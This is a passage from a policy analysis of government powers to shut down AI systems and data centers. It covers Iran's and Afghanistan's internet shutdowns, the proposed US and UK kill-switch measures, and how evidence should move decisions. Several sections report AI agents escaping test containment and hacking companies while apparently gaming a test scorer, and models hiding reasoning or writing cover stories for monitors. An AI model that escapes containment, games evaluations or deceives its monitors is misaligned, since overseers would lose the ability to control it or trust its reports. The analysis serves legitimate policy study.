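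Iranian officials have considered going further. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that month that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut off the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. He may have been exaggerating to justify restrictions on Starlink. A national power cut would cost far more than an internet shutdown and disrupt the government's own work.

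### Afghanistan's 48 hours

Afghanistan's Taliban government reversed a national shutdown after two days. In mid-September 2025 its supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, banned fiber-optic internet in Balkh province to "prevent vice", a spokesman said. The cutoff soon spread to at least nine other provinces. Officials later reconnected banks, commercial centers and government offices in some provinces, according to the United Nations mission's report *Out of reach* (UNAMA, 2025). Akhundzada reportedly ignored officials who warned him of the economic damage, according to The National's *Mobile and internet networks return to Afghanistan after nationwide shutdown* (2025).

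At 5 p.m. on September 29, all of Afghanistan lost internet and mobile phone service. Banks could not process payments, airlines canceled flights, and people could not call ambulances. A doctor told UNAMA that five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital could not summon more staff. The police had to send messages by radio and motorcycle, and government offices could not process passports. A journalist said some Taliban members were so worried that they tried to flee.

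Service returned around 5 p.m. on October 1. A Taliban official said the prime minister, Hassan Akhund, had ordered it restored, according to Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister's Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025). The government has not explained why. Foreign officials, analysts and an aide to an Afghan official thought some leaders had most likely recognized that the country could not sustain the shutdown, according to Deccan Herald's *Afghanistan's digital dark age*.

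There seems to be no reliable estimate of what Afghanistan's two-day shutdown cost. The country's economy produces about $50 million a day, so the lost output can hardly have exceeded $100 million. Iran's government accepted a loss perhaps 36 times as large. Even allowing for Afghanistan's poverty, the size of the loss cannot by itself explain why Iran's government held out and Afghanistan's did not.

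The leaders' own position explains more. Iran's rulers feared an uprising and then a foreign attack, and they had arranged to stay online themselves. The Taliban's leader was trying to stop immoral behavior, which did not endanger his government, and the shutdown disabled the police and ministries that kept him in power. The comparison suggests that a government will accept large losses when it feels threatened and other people bear most of them. However, two cases cannot establish a rule, and Afghanistan's leaders also disagreed with each other.

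### Applying this to AI facilities

Iran's internet shutdown cost it about as much each day as six new 100-megawatt AI data centers earn, at the Carnegie researchers' rate. The government still acted within hours, even though businesses depended on the internet. Leaders might disconnect data centers just as quickly, and on equally uncertain evidence, if they saw an AI system as a threat to their own power, for instance because it had entered military networks.

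Governments might not respond the same way to a danger to the public. Iran's government was protecting itself, often at the public's expense. Leaders with the same priorities might tolerate an AI system that endangered people abroad or helped criminals at home. They would be especially reluctant to disconnect a system that ran their surveillance or, like Grok, helped their army.

The losses from an AI shutdown would also fall on different people. Iran's losses fell on millions of shopkeepers, programmers and content producers who had little influence as individuals, while organized businesses obtained exemptions. A hyperscaler is a single company that already has lobbyists, so it could press for an exemption much more effectively. An exemption would also be more dangerous in an AI shutdown, because a single exempt data center could keep a dangerous model running, whereas a bank that stays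 online during a protest does little to help the protesters.

Iran also had practice, having cut off the internet during protests in 2019 and a war in 2025. Its officials knew which networks to switch off and what would probably happen next. No government has comparable experience of disconnecting AI facilities during a loss of control. An internet shutdown also directly hinders protesters inside the country, whereas disconnecting domestic AI facilities might leave copies of the system running abroad.

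### Limits set by courts

Many of the governments that use shutdowns most often are authoritarian. India, a democracy, is the main exception, and its courts have tried to limit the practice without forbidding it. In August 2019 the national government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut phone and internet service there. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the restrictions because they kept journalists from working.

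In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on January 10, 2020, India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and trade conducted over the internet, although the state may restrict both. A shutdown must be necessary and proportionate, and it cannot be indefinite. Officials must publish their orders so that people can challenge them, and a committee must review the orders regularly. The judges told officials to review the restrictions in Kashmir but did not restore service there. High-speed mobile internet returned only in February 2021, a year and a half after the cutoff.

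In November 2020 India's government limited each suspension order to 15 days, but officials can issue another when it expires. New rules in 2024 kept this limit and the requirement to publish the orders. Rosson and Anthonio write that Indian authorities must "technically" publish them, which implies that they do not always do so. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, the second most of any country. Most Indian shutdowns are narrower than Iran's, affecting particular regions and often single districts, according to the Internet Society (2026).

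Other courts and lawmakers have been stricter. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, a group of West African states, declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful, and Bangladesh considered outlawing shutdowns. Civil society groups in Kenya have asked the High Court to rule on four shutdowns there.

Limits like India's would not stop a government from disconnecting an AI facility in an emergency. India's Supreme Court did not rule on the Kashmir cutoff until five months after it began. The limits would matter more the longer an order lasted. Under a 15-day rule, the US Commerce Department would have had to renew its order against Anthropic once, and under a publication rule it would have had to publish reasons that outside experts could examine. If a dangerous model required a shutdown of many months, officials would have to justify it again every 15 days, while the operator's losses and its incentive to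 sue kept growing.

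## Emergency shutdown powers proposed in Washington and London

Few governments have written rules for shutting down AI. In the summer of 2026, legislators in Washington and London proposed emergency shutdown powers. The American bill would let an official order an AI company to stop a system. The British amendment would go further and let a minister close the data center. Neither has become law.

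### What existing AI laws cover

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and they came from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system that is already running. The others suspend a service or end someone's right to use it. California's law, for example, requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's labeling of AI-made content. The system keeps running for everyone else.

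The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not let any public authority press it. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, so no particular agency is responsible. Vietnam's authorities can suspend a system after a serious incident. None of the 40 covers the servers, chips or power supply. The survey leaves out general emergency and national security laws, which might allow a government to disconnect a data center. The survey is therefore better evidence of how little governments have prepared than of what they could legally do.

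### The American bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House on July 23, 2026. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to take these steps once a "covered incident" had occurred.

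Four kinds of event outside structured testing would count as covered incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

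The secretary could not issue an order merely because an incident looked likely. But when writing rules on how companies must prepare, the secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down or returning to an earlier version, for use when there was evidence of a "credible risk". Some supporters blur this distinction. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill empowers the government to act on a credible risk.

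Perez objects that the order power responds to a completed incident instead of imminent harm. This is a fair criticism of the threshold of ten deaths or $100 million, but the other three triggers require no harm. A model that hid a single action from its monitors would qualify, which could let officials act early. Misuse by people is a bigger gap. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic, but the worry then was that hackers would exploit Fable 5, which probably met none of the four conditions.

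A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the Carnegie researchers' rate, a new 100-megawatt data center earns about $6.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would roughly equal the revenue from 300 megawatts. A company whose model ran on a gigawatt would lose about three times as much revenue by obeying as it would pay in fines. But the government could also ask a court to enforce the order, so the company could not count on paying fines indefinitely instead of complying.

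The order would go to the company that operates the AI and, as Perez points out, would not apply to firms that only supply the computing power. The strongest measure the bill allows is therefore suspending an AI service. If the company could no longer stop its own model, the secretary would need another law to have the electricity cut off.

The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. In September the president and executives from six technology companies signed an accord that recommends internal controls and outside audits. Perez notes that the accord does not mention halting an AI system.

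### The British amendment

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the rules that protect essential services from hackers and extend them to larger data centers. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed adding "last-resort powers" to it. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations letting the secretary of state, a government minister, shut down data centers or the AI systems in them during an emergency.

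The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important computer network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life. The power would apply whether the AI acted by itself or a person directed it, so it would cover the misuse that the American bill mostly omits.

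The amendment's powers could be used before a catastrophe had begun, but only after a network had been compromised. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued that the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The wording makes this doubtful, because a system still in development might not have compromised any network.

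Eleven MPs from several parties, including John McDonnell of Labour and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, sponsored the amendment. The House of Commons debated it on June 16, but the bill went to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a broader version there, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version also covers companies that deploy AI widely and adds prison terms for failing to prepare for a shutdown. Kidron separately proposed that makers of certain AI products show that the products cannot evade shutdown, then get approval from the government's AI Security Institute before releasing them in Britain.

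| | American bill | British amendment, Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Secretary of state |
| What the government could stop | An AI system | An AI system or a whole data center |
| Preparation | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Shutdown equipment, secure lines to the government, regular drills |
| Explanation to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
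| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it |
| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day | Two years in prison and a fine |
| Conditions for restarting | None | The operator must report on the incident and take steps to prevent another |

The British right to go to the High Court applies when officials themselves enforce the rules, for example by closing a building. The text does not clearly extend that right to the original shutdown order.

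The UK government rejected the proposal in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Ministers also declined to support a separate bill from Sobel but were exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

On October 19 the government introduced its own amendment, which is meant to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither chamber appears to have adopted the shutdown clause, but in November the Business, Innovation, Science and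 Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "Power to stop" among ten gaps in British AI rules.

### Objections and replies

The Cabinet Office argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. In the decision rule, this argument implies that s, the share of harm that acting would prevent, is small. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo similarly predicted to the BBC that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

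The argument is strong for a system with copies in many countries but much weaker for an AI attacking British hospitals from a British data center, since closing the building might stop most of the harm. Months earlier, Miotti had argued in support of Sobel's amendment that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats within its borders. A government that thought a shutdown would be useless in some emergencies could still want the power for others.

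Ministers could also argue that the bill already gives them enough power. It lets them issue directions to regulated organizations when national security is at risk. A minister called these powers "essential last-resort levers" in a Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site. But the minister's examples were mild, such as making an organization remove an intruder from its network. The minister did not mention shutdown equipment or drills, and without them a shutdown order might take too long to carry out.

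Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports an industry objection that a kill switch "only solves half the problem" because British firms rely on foreign technology. During the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70% to 80% of the country's public cloud market (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). This dependence would also make the power harder to use, because closing one of those companies' data centers could interrupt the government's own services. Stopping a single AI system while leaving the rest of the building running would be much less disruptive.

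A shutdown mechanism could become a target. In the same debate, an MP warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Perez accepts that an attacker could impersonate the authorities, and proposes checking each command through a system the AI cannot influence.

The main civil liberties concern is that governments could use these powers in secret or too broadly. A British minister could switch off a popular AI service and wait up to seven days before explaining the decision to Parliament. Under the American bill, public records laws would not cover the information that companies submit, so outside experts might never see the evidence for an order. Court review offers some protection, but judges may rule only after the service has been off for months, as with India's internet shutdowns.

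Supporters of the American bill also expect critics to say it would slow innovation. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who thinks companies that can reliably stop their systems will win more customers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though those voters might feel differently about an order that shut down a service they used every day.

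### How a law could make officials more willing

People with the power to stop something do not always use it. Perez describes a man who became trapped in an escalator at a Massachusetts train station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez also had two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, and in 340 of those cases someone could have. Legal authority would therefore probably solve only part of the problem, although the reports are not a representative sample and some of the classifications were difficult.

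A law could help by naming one person to decide. President Trump's June executive order on AI divides security tasks among five senior officials without putting any of them in charge, so each could assume that another would act. The American bill would give the decision to the homeland security secretary, who could not easily make that assumption.

Deciding in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown would protect officials who order one. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of highly capable models would cause a catastrophe if left running, and that 80% of those would first hide something from their monitors, as would 4% of the harmless models. Discovering that a model had hidden something would then raise the probability that it would cause a catastrophe from 0.5% to about 9%. If Congress made such concealment grounds for a shutdown, the secretary would only have to show that it had happened,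 which is much easier than proving that the model would cause a catastrophe. If the model later turned out to be harmless, the secretary could say that Congress had chosen the trigger.

Compensation could reduce the damage to business confidence. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a year-long shutdown cost investors up to about $240 million per site. If they expected a court to award them half of any loss, that figure would fall to $120 million. But the state would have to pay the award, which might make a finance ministry more reluctant to approve a shutdown.

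Drills and shutdown equipment would make an order more effective. Perez found that legal authority was usually what was missing in incidents where a stop was possible but nobody had the means to carry it out. For AI that acts with little supervision, however, technical capacity was missing in 30 of 35 cases. If preparation raised s from 0.1 to 0.3 in the original $50 billion example, the evidence threshold would fall from 5% to about 1.7%.

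A law can also make a government's inaction harder to hide. Once a company reported an incident, there would be a record that the government knew about it. But both proposals require officials to explain only the orders they give, not the ones they decide against. The British amendment comes closer to exposing inaction, because it would make the government report to Parliament every six months on potential causes of AI emergencies. A reluctant secretary would face more pressure if required to tell a congressional committee about each incident that did not lead to an order.

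### When a legal trigger becomes a reason to wait

The same law could give a reluctant official an excuse not to act. In the concealment example, one dangerous model in five hides nothing beforehand. If other evidence suggested that such a model was dangerous, the secretary could say that no covered incident had occurred and that Congress had not authorized an order. A company's lawyers could also argue that Congress, by setting specific conditions for a shutdown, had meant to rule out using export controls for the same purpose. The government might then find it harder to repeat what it did in June.

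Officials would also depend on the company to tell them that a trigger had been met. The American bill allows 15 days for an incident report, and a company unsure whether its model had concealed something might take longer. California and New York require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but Perez notes that neither state authorizes anyone to stop the model.

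In the original example, disconnecting the facilities was worth the cost once a catastrophe was more than 1% likely. Under the British wording, a court might not consider a 1% chance a "reasonable likelihood", even with $10 trillion at stake, so cautious government lawyers might advise the minister to wait for stronger evidence.

Perez instead proposes an emergency power to avert serious, imminent harm. It would also apply to the companies supplying the computing power, and each order would expire after a short time unless officials justified it again. A brief order is less disruptive than a long one, so officials could reasonably issue it on weaker evidence and use the time to investigate. Legislators could also set a lower trigger for milder measures. In the earlier illustrative figures, suspending one AI service was worthwhile above 0.1% and disconnecting the facilities only above about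 1.2%, so a single trigger would be too strict for the suspension or too loose for the disconnection.

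## What evidence has moved decision-makers

No government appears to have had to decide whether to disconnect a data center because the AI inside it was out of control. But governments have seen weaker signs of danger, and their reactions give some idea of what would persuade them. In June 2026, a demonstration by Amazon's researchers was enough for the US government to force two AI models offline within about a day. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's computers during a test, and no government suspended anything.

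### What a threshold demands

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate of probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. To update them, multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

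Suppose officials initially think an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the original $50 billion example, disconnecting it was worthwhile if that chance was above 1%. Raising their estimate from 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to 1% (odds of 1 to 99) would take evidence about 10 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't. A country that counted only 2% of the harm had a threshold of 50%, so it would need evidence about 1,000 times likelier if the danger is real.

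| Starting estimate | Ratio needed to reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 1,100 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 110 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | none | 11 | about 100 |

Two officials can therefore read the same report and reasonably disagree about a shutdown, because starting estimates of the risk vary widely. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote in September 2026 that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. That figure covers all AI rather than one system, but someone who believed it would need little more evidence to justify drastic action.

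### Four kinds of evidence

The next table applies the rule to four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest. All the percentages are illustrative. The last column starts from 0.1% each time.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it before a catastrophe if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behavior in a laboratory test | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.3% |
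| A contained incident outside the laboratory | 30% | 3% | 10 | 1% |
| Damage traced to an AI | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 9% |
| An attack still under way | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% |

Evidence that an AI is dangerous is stronger when harmless systems rarely produce it, so alarming evidence can still be weak. Researchers design laboratory tests to tempt a model into misbehaving, so many harmless models will fail them. An AI attack that nobody can stop has few innocent explanations, although a human hacker may be directing the AI.

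Tests also lose value if models can tell when they are being tested. If dangerous models learned to behave well under observation and failed only 20% of the time, as the harmless ones do, the ratio of the two failure rates would be 1, and neither a pass nor a fail would help officials identify the dangerous models.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, isolated from each other. Perez recounts that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

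Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it. It announced that an autonomous system had broken in but that it could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI took four days to trace the attack to its own agents. It then named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

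Investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. This makes the incident less worrying, because the agents apparently were not trying to harm Hugging Face, but also more worrying, because they broke into a company over something as trivial as a test score and might do more damage with a more important goal. Solender and Curi report that the investigation was incomplete and limited in scope.

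The American government's first response was mild. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment, while others called for more transparency (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The AI Kill Switch Act was also introduced that day, and *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the incident as a reason for the bill.

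Congress paid more attention after OpenAI published a technical report in late August. On September 10, Senator Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. He called the company "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue, and complained that the report left out many important details. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). His request suggests he thought those agencies still could not judge the danger for themselves seven weeks after the breach was disclosed.

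That week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ABC News notes that Congress has a poor record of acting on such proposals. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, but little came of it.

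The White House kept to voluntary measures. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and its accord with technology companies on September 29, and that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI itself slowed the release of a model.

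The July reaction looks weaker than the one in June, although the evidence of lost control was much stronger. The main reason may be that Hugging Face had already ended the attack by the time any official knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. In the decision rule, disconnecting OpenAI's data centers could prevent only some future incident, which OpenAI was promising to prevent itself. In June, by contrast, the models were on sale and officials feared that hackers would use them any day. The July response shows that a contained incident can lead to investigations and bills, but it is weak evidence about what the government would do if the agents were still loose.

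### Later disclosures

Other companies soon reported similar events. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

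Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of lost control than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around them, whereas Anthropic had misdescribed the setting to its agents and failed to close it off. A harmless but careless model might have acted as Anthropic's agents did. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

These incidents were not independent, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would have a combined ratio of 100 and raise a probability of 0.1% to about 9%. But the companies were running similar tests on similar kinds of models, so a shared weakness in how the industry builds test environments could explain several incidents at once. The incidents also involved different systems, and a break-in by Gemini is only weak evidence of whether Claude is dangerous.

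Officials could draw two opposite lessons from the series of break-ins. If break-ins are common, harmless models must cause many of them, and the next one should alarm people less. For example, if 30% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones had such incidents, dangerous models would be only twice as likely to have one, rather than ten times. A government that drew only this lesson would get used to the warnings. But repeated failures at several leading companies are also a reason to raise the initial estimate of how likely each of their models is to be dangerous.

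### Employees' fears about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the accounts of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models to be difficult or impossible to control. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

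These are secondhand reports of laboratory tests on the evidence scale. The sources are anonymous and outsiders have not seen the results, so a cautious official would discount the reports. But the sources know the systems better than any government does. Many of them would also presumably lose money if their employers stopped releasing models, so they are unlikely to exaggerate results that could lead to that.

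One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, laboratory evidence will become less reliable just as models become more dangerous, and governments will have to rely on incidents outside the laboratory.

The companies did not deny that the problem exists. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This matters to a host government because a model that a company decides not to sell may still be running in a data center. No government appears to have publicly ordered either company to stop running a model since the report.

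### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Governments have a longer record of dealing with AI that has already done harm. Perez drew his 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog. He started with 1,480 reports, set aside 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the remaining incidents without access to the other's answers.

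Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. Perez did not count a withdrawal as stopping the system if it came after the harm was complete. The table shows what stopped the system in the remaining incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
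| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off service | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Agencies and courts together stopped 99 systems, about 8% of the total. Providers of the underlying infrastructure stopped fewer than 3%, and their action is the most similar to disconnecting a data center. Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped more often than simple tools (32% compared with 18%), perhaps because people are warier of them or because they are more dangerous.

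The two AI models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, and Perez settled the disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and corrected five. A bigger weakness is that the database holds only publicly reported incidents, so it may miss cases where someone quietly stopped a system before it did harm. Most entries also concern problems such as deepfakes and biased software, and only two involve a system resisting an attempt to stop it. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often governments would ignore a catastrophe in progress.

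The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how quickly governments can act once people have died. The plane's automated flight software contributed to two crashes. The plane kept flying after the first, in October 2018. After the second, on March 10, 2019, regulators acted before any investigator had established the cause. China grounded the plane within a day, European regulators did so on March 12, and the United States followed on March 13.

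Two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months are much harder to attribute to bad luck or pilot error than a single crash. The aviation authority of the United States, where Boeing builds the aircraft, was the last major one to act. This fits the idea that dependence causes delay, though the delay was only two days. Airlines could also fly other aircraft in the meantime, whereas a government whose hospitals and banks relied on one AI model might not have a replacement ready.

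### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

No government has dealt with an AI attack that was still spreading, so the closest evidence comes from role-play. In 2025, Predd and colleagues at RAND ran four two-hour sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. As in their exercise about a Chinese AI program, players acted as the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

The 50 players included 17 current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth exercise came from government, but the third had one official and 11 analysts, most of them junior.

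In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupting much of the country. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and begun to seize factories, and nobody knew their goals.

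In every exercise, the players wanted above all to know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They did not think the government could deter China and seek its help at the same time.

Players described some measures as "no-regret" responses because they made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. The second measure is the most direct evidence that experienced officials would be willing to disconnect a facility on suspicion. Isolating a data center stops an attack from that site whether a Chinese hacker or a runaway AI controls the machines, so officials would not first have to determine who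 was responsible, which was the hardest question. Fear of further attacks also made players more willing to take disruptive preventive steps.

Players were much less sure about anything larger. In all four exercises they doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a wide scale, and they asked which ones it could turn off separately. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how much economic damage their own emergency measures would do. They also expected to depend on the companies that make and run the systems, some of them foreign. By the second turn they were discussing options ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

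Role-play has limits as evidence. The players lost nothing by recommending a shutdown, and they heard from no operator about what it would cost. RAND invited many of them because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. The scenario raised the idea of shutting down digital systems, and the second turn gave players a confirmed culprit, which real officials might not have for months. Predd and colleagues also designed the scenario to emphasize loss of control. Their report describes what players discussed but doesn't count how many favored each measure, so it cannot show how a real committee would vote. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would not know. Even with full access to its own records, OpenAI needed four days to recognize its own agents, and a government could easily need longer.

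### The Groningen gas field

The Dutch government closed a major source of its own revenue, the Groningen gas field in the north of the Netherlands, because of growing evidence of harm. There is no comparable example in AI. Groningen was one of the world's largest gas fields. Shell and ExxonMobil extracted the gas through a joint company from 1963, and most of the profit went to the state, about €363 billion according to a later parliamentary inquiry. Most Dutch homes also burned Groningen gas, in boilers designed for its composition.

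Gas extraction from the Groningen field in the Netherlands made the ground settle and caused small earthquakes, which officials had long treated as a nuisance. On August 16, 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake, the strongest the field has produced, damaged houses around the village of Huizinge. In January 2013 the State Supervision of Mines, the government regulator, linked the earthquakes to the rate of production, warned that stronger ones were possible and advised cutting production as quickly and as far as was realistic.

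The government ordered more studies instead. Production rose from about 48 billion cubic meters in 2012 to about 54 billion in 2013, when gas brought the state roughly €15 billion. Limits on production began in 2014, and a court tightened them. Another strong earthquake hit the area in January 2018, and that March the cabinet decided to end production by 2030. It later brought the date forward, and production stopped on October 1, 2023, more than ten years after the regulator's advice.

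The regulator's warning was better evidence than most governments are likely to get about an AI system. It came from a public body with technical expertise and access to the data, after an earthquake that people had felt. The government still did not cut gas production promptly. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the oil companies had systematically ignored the interests of people in Groningen. They were a small share of Dutch voters, while the whole country benefited from the gas, so the government probably counted much less harm than it was causing.

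By 2018, lower prices and the production limits had also reduced the state's annual gas income to around €3 billion, so the cabinet was giving up much less by acting than it would have in 2013. It is hard to tell how much this influenced ministers and how much the new earthquake did.

The case also gives some grounds for optimism. The government closed the field with a great deal of gas still in the ground. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine sent gas prices soaring in 2022, ministers kept some wells running for an extra year as a reserve but did not return to large-scale production. Once the government had finally accepted the danger, it kept to its decision even when doing so became more expensive. The earthquakes were frightening and destructive but had not killed large numbers of people, and ministers might have acted faster if the regulator had warned of thousands of deaths.

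### Waiting for proof

Although the Dutch government delayed for ten years, closing the field still reduced the danger. With AI, however, the clearest evidence may arrive too late for a shutdown to help. Barnett warns that there may be no clear signal at the point of no return, and that the first dangerous system might not look dangerous. It could be a model that speeds up AI research and so helps to build a more harmful successor.

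The four kinds of evidence show how bad the timing could be in the original example of a $50 billion shutdown and a $10 trillion catastrophe, if the dangerous system spreads as the evidence accumulates. The shares in the third column are also illustrative.

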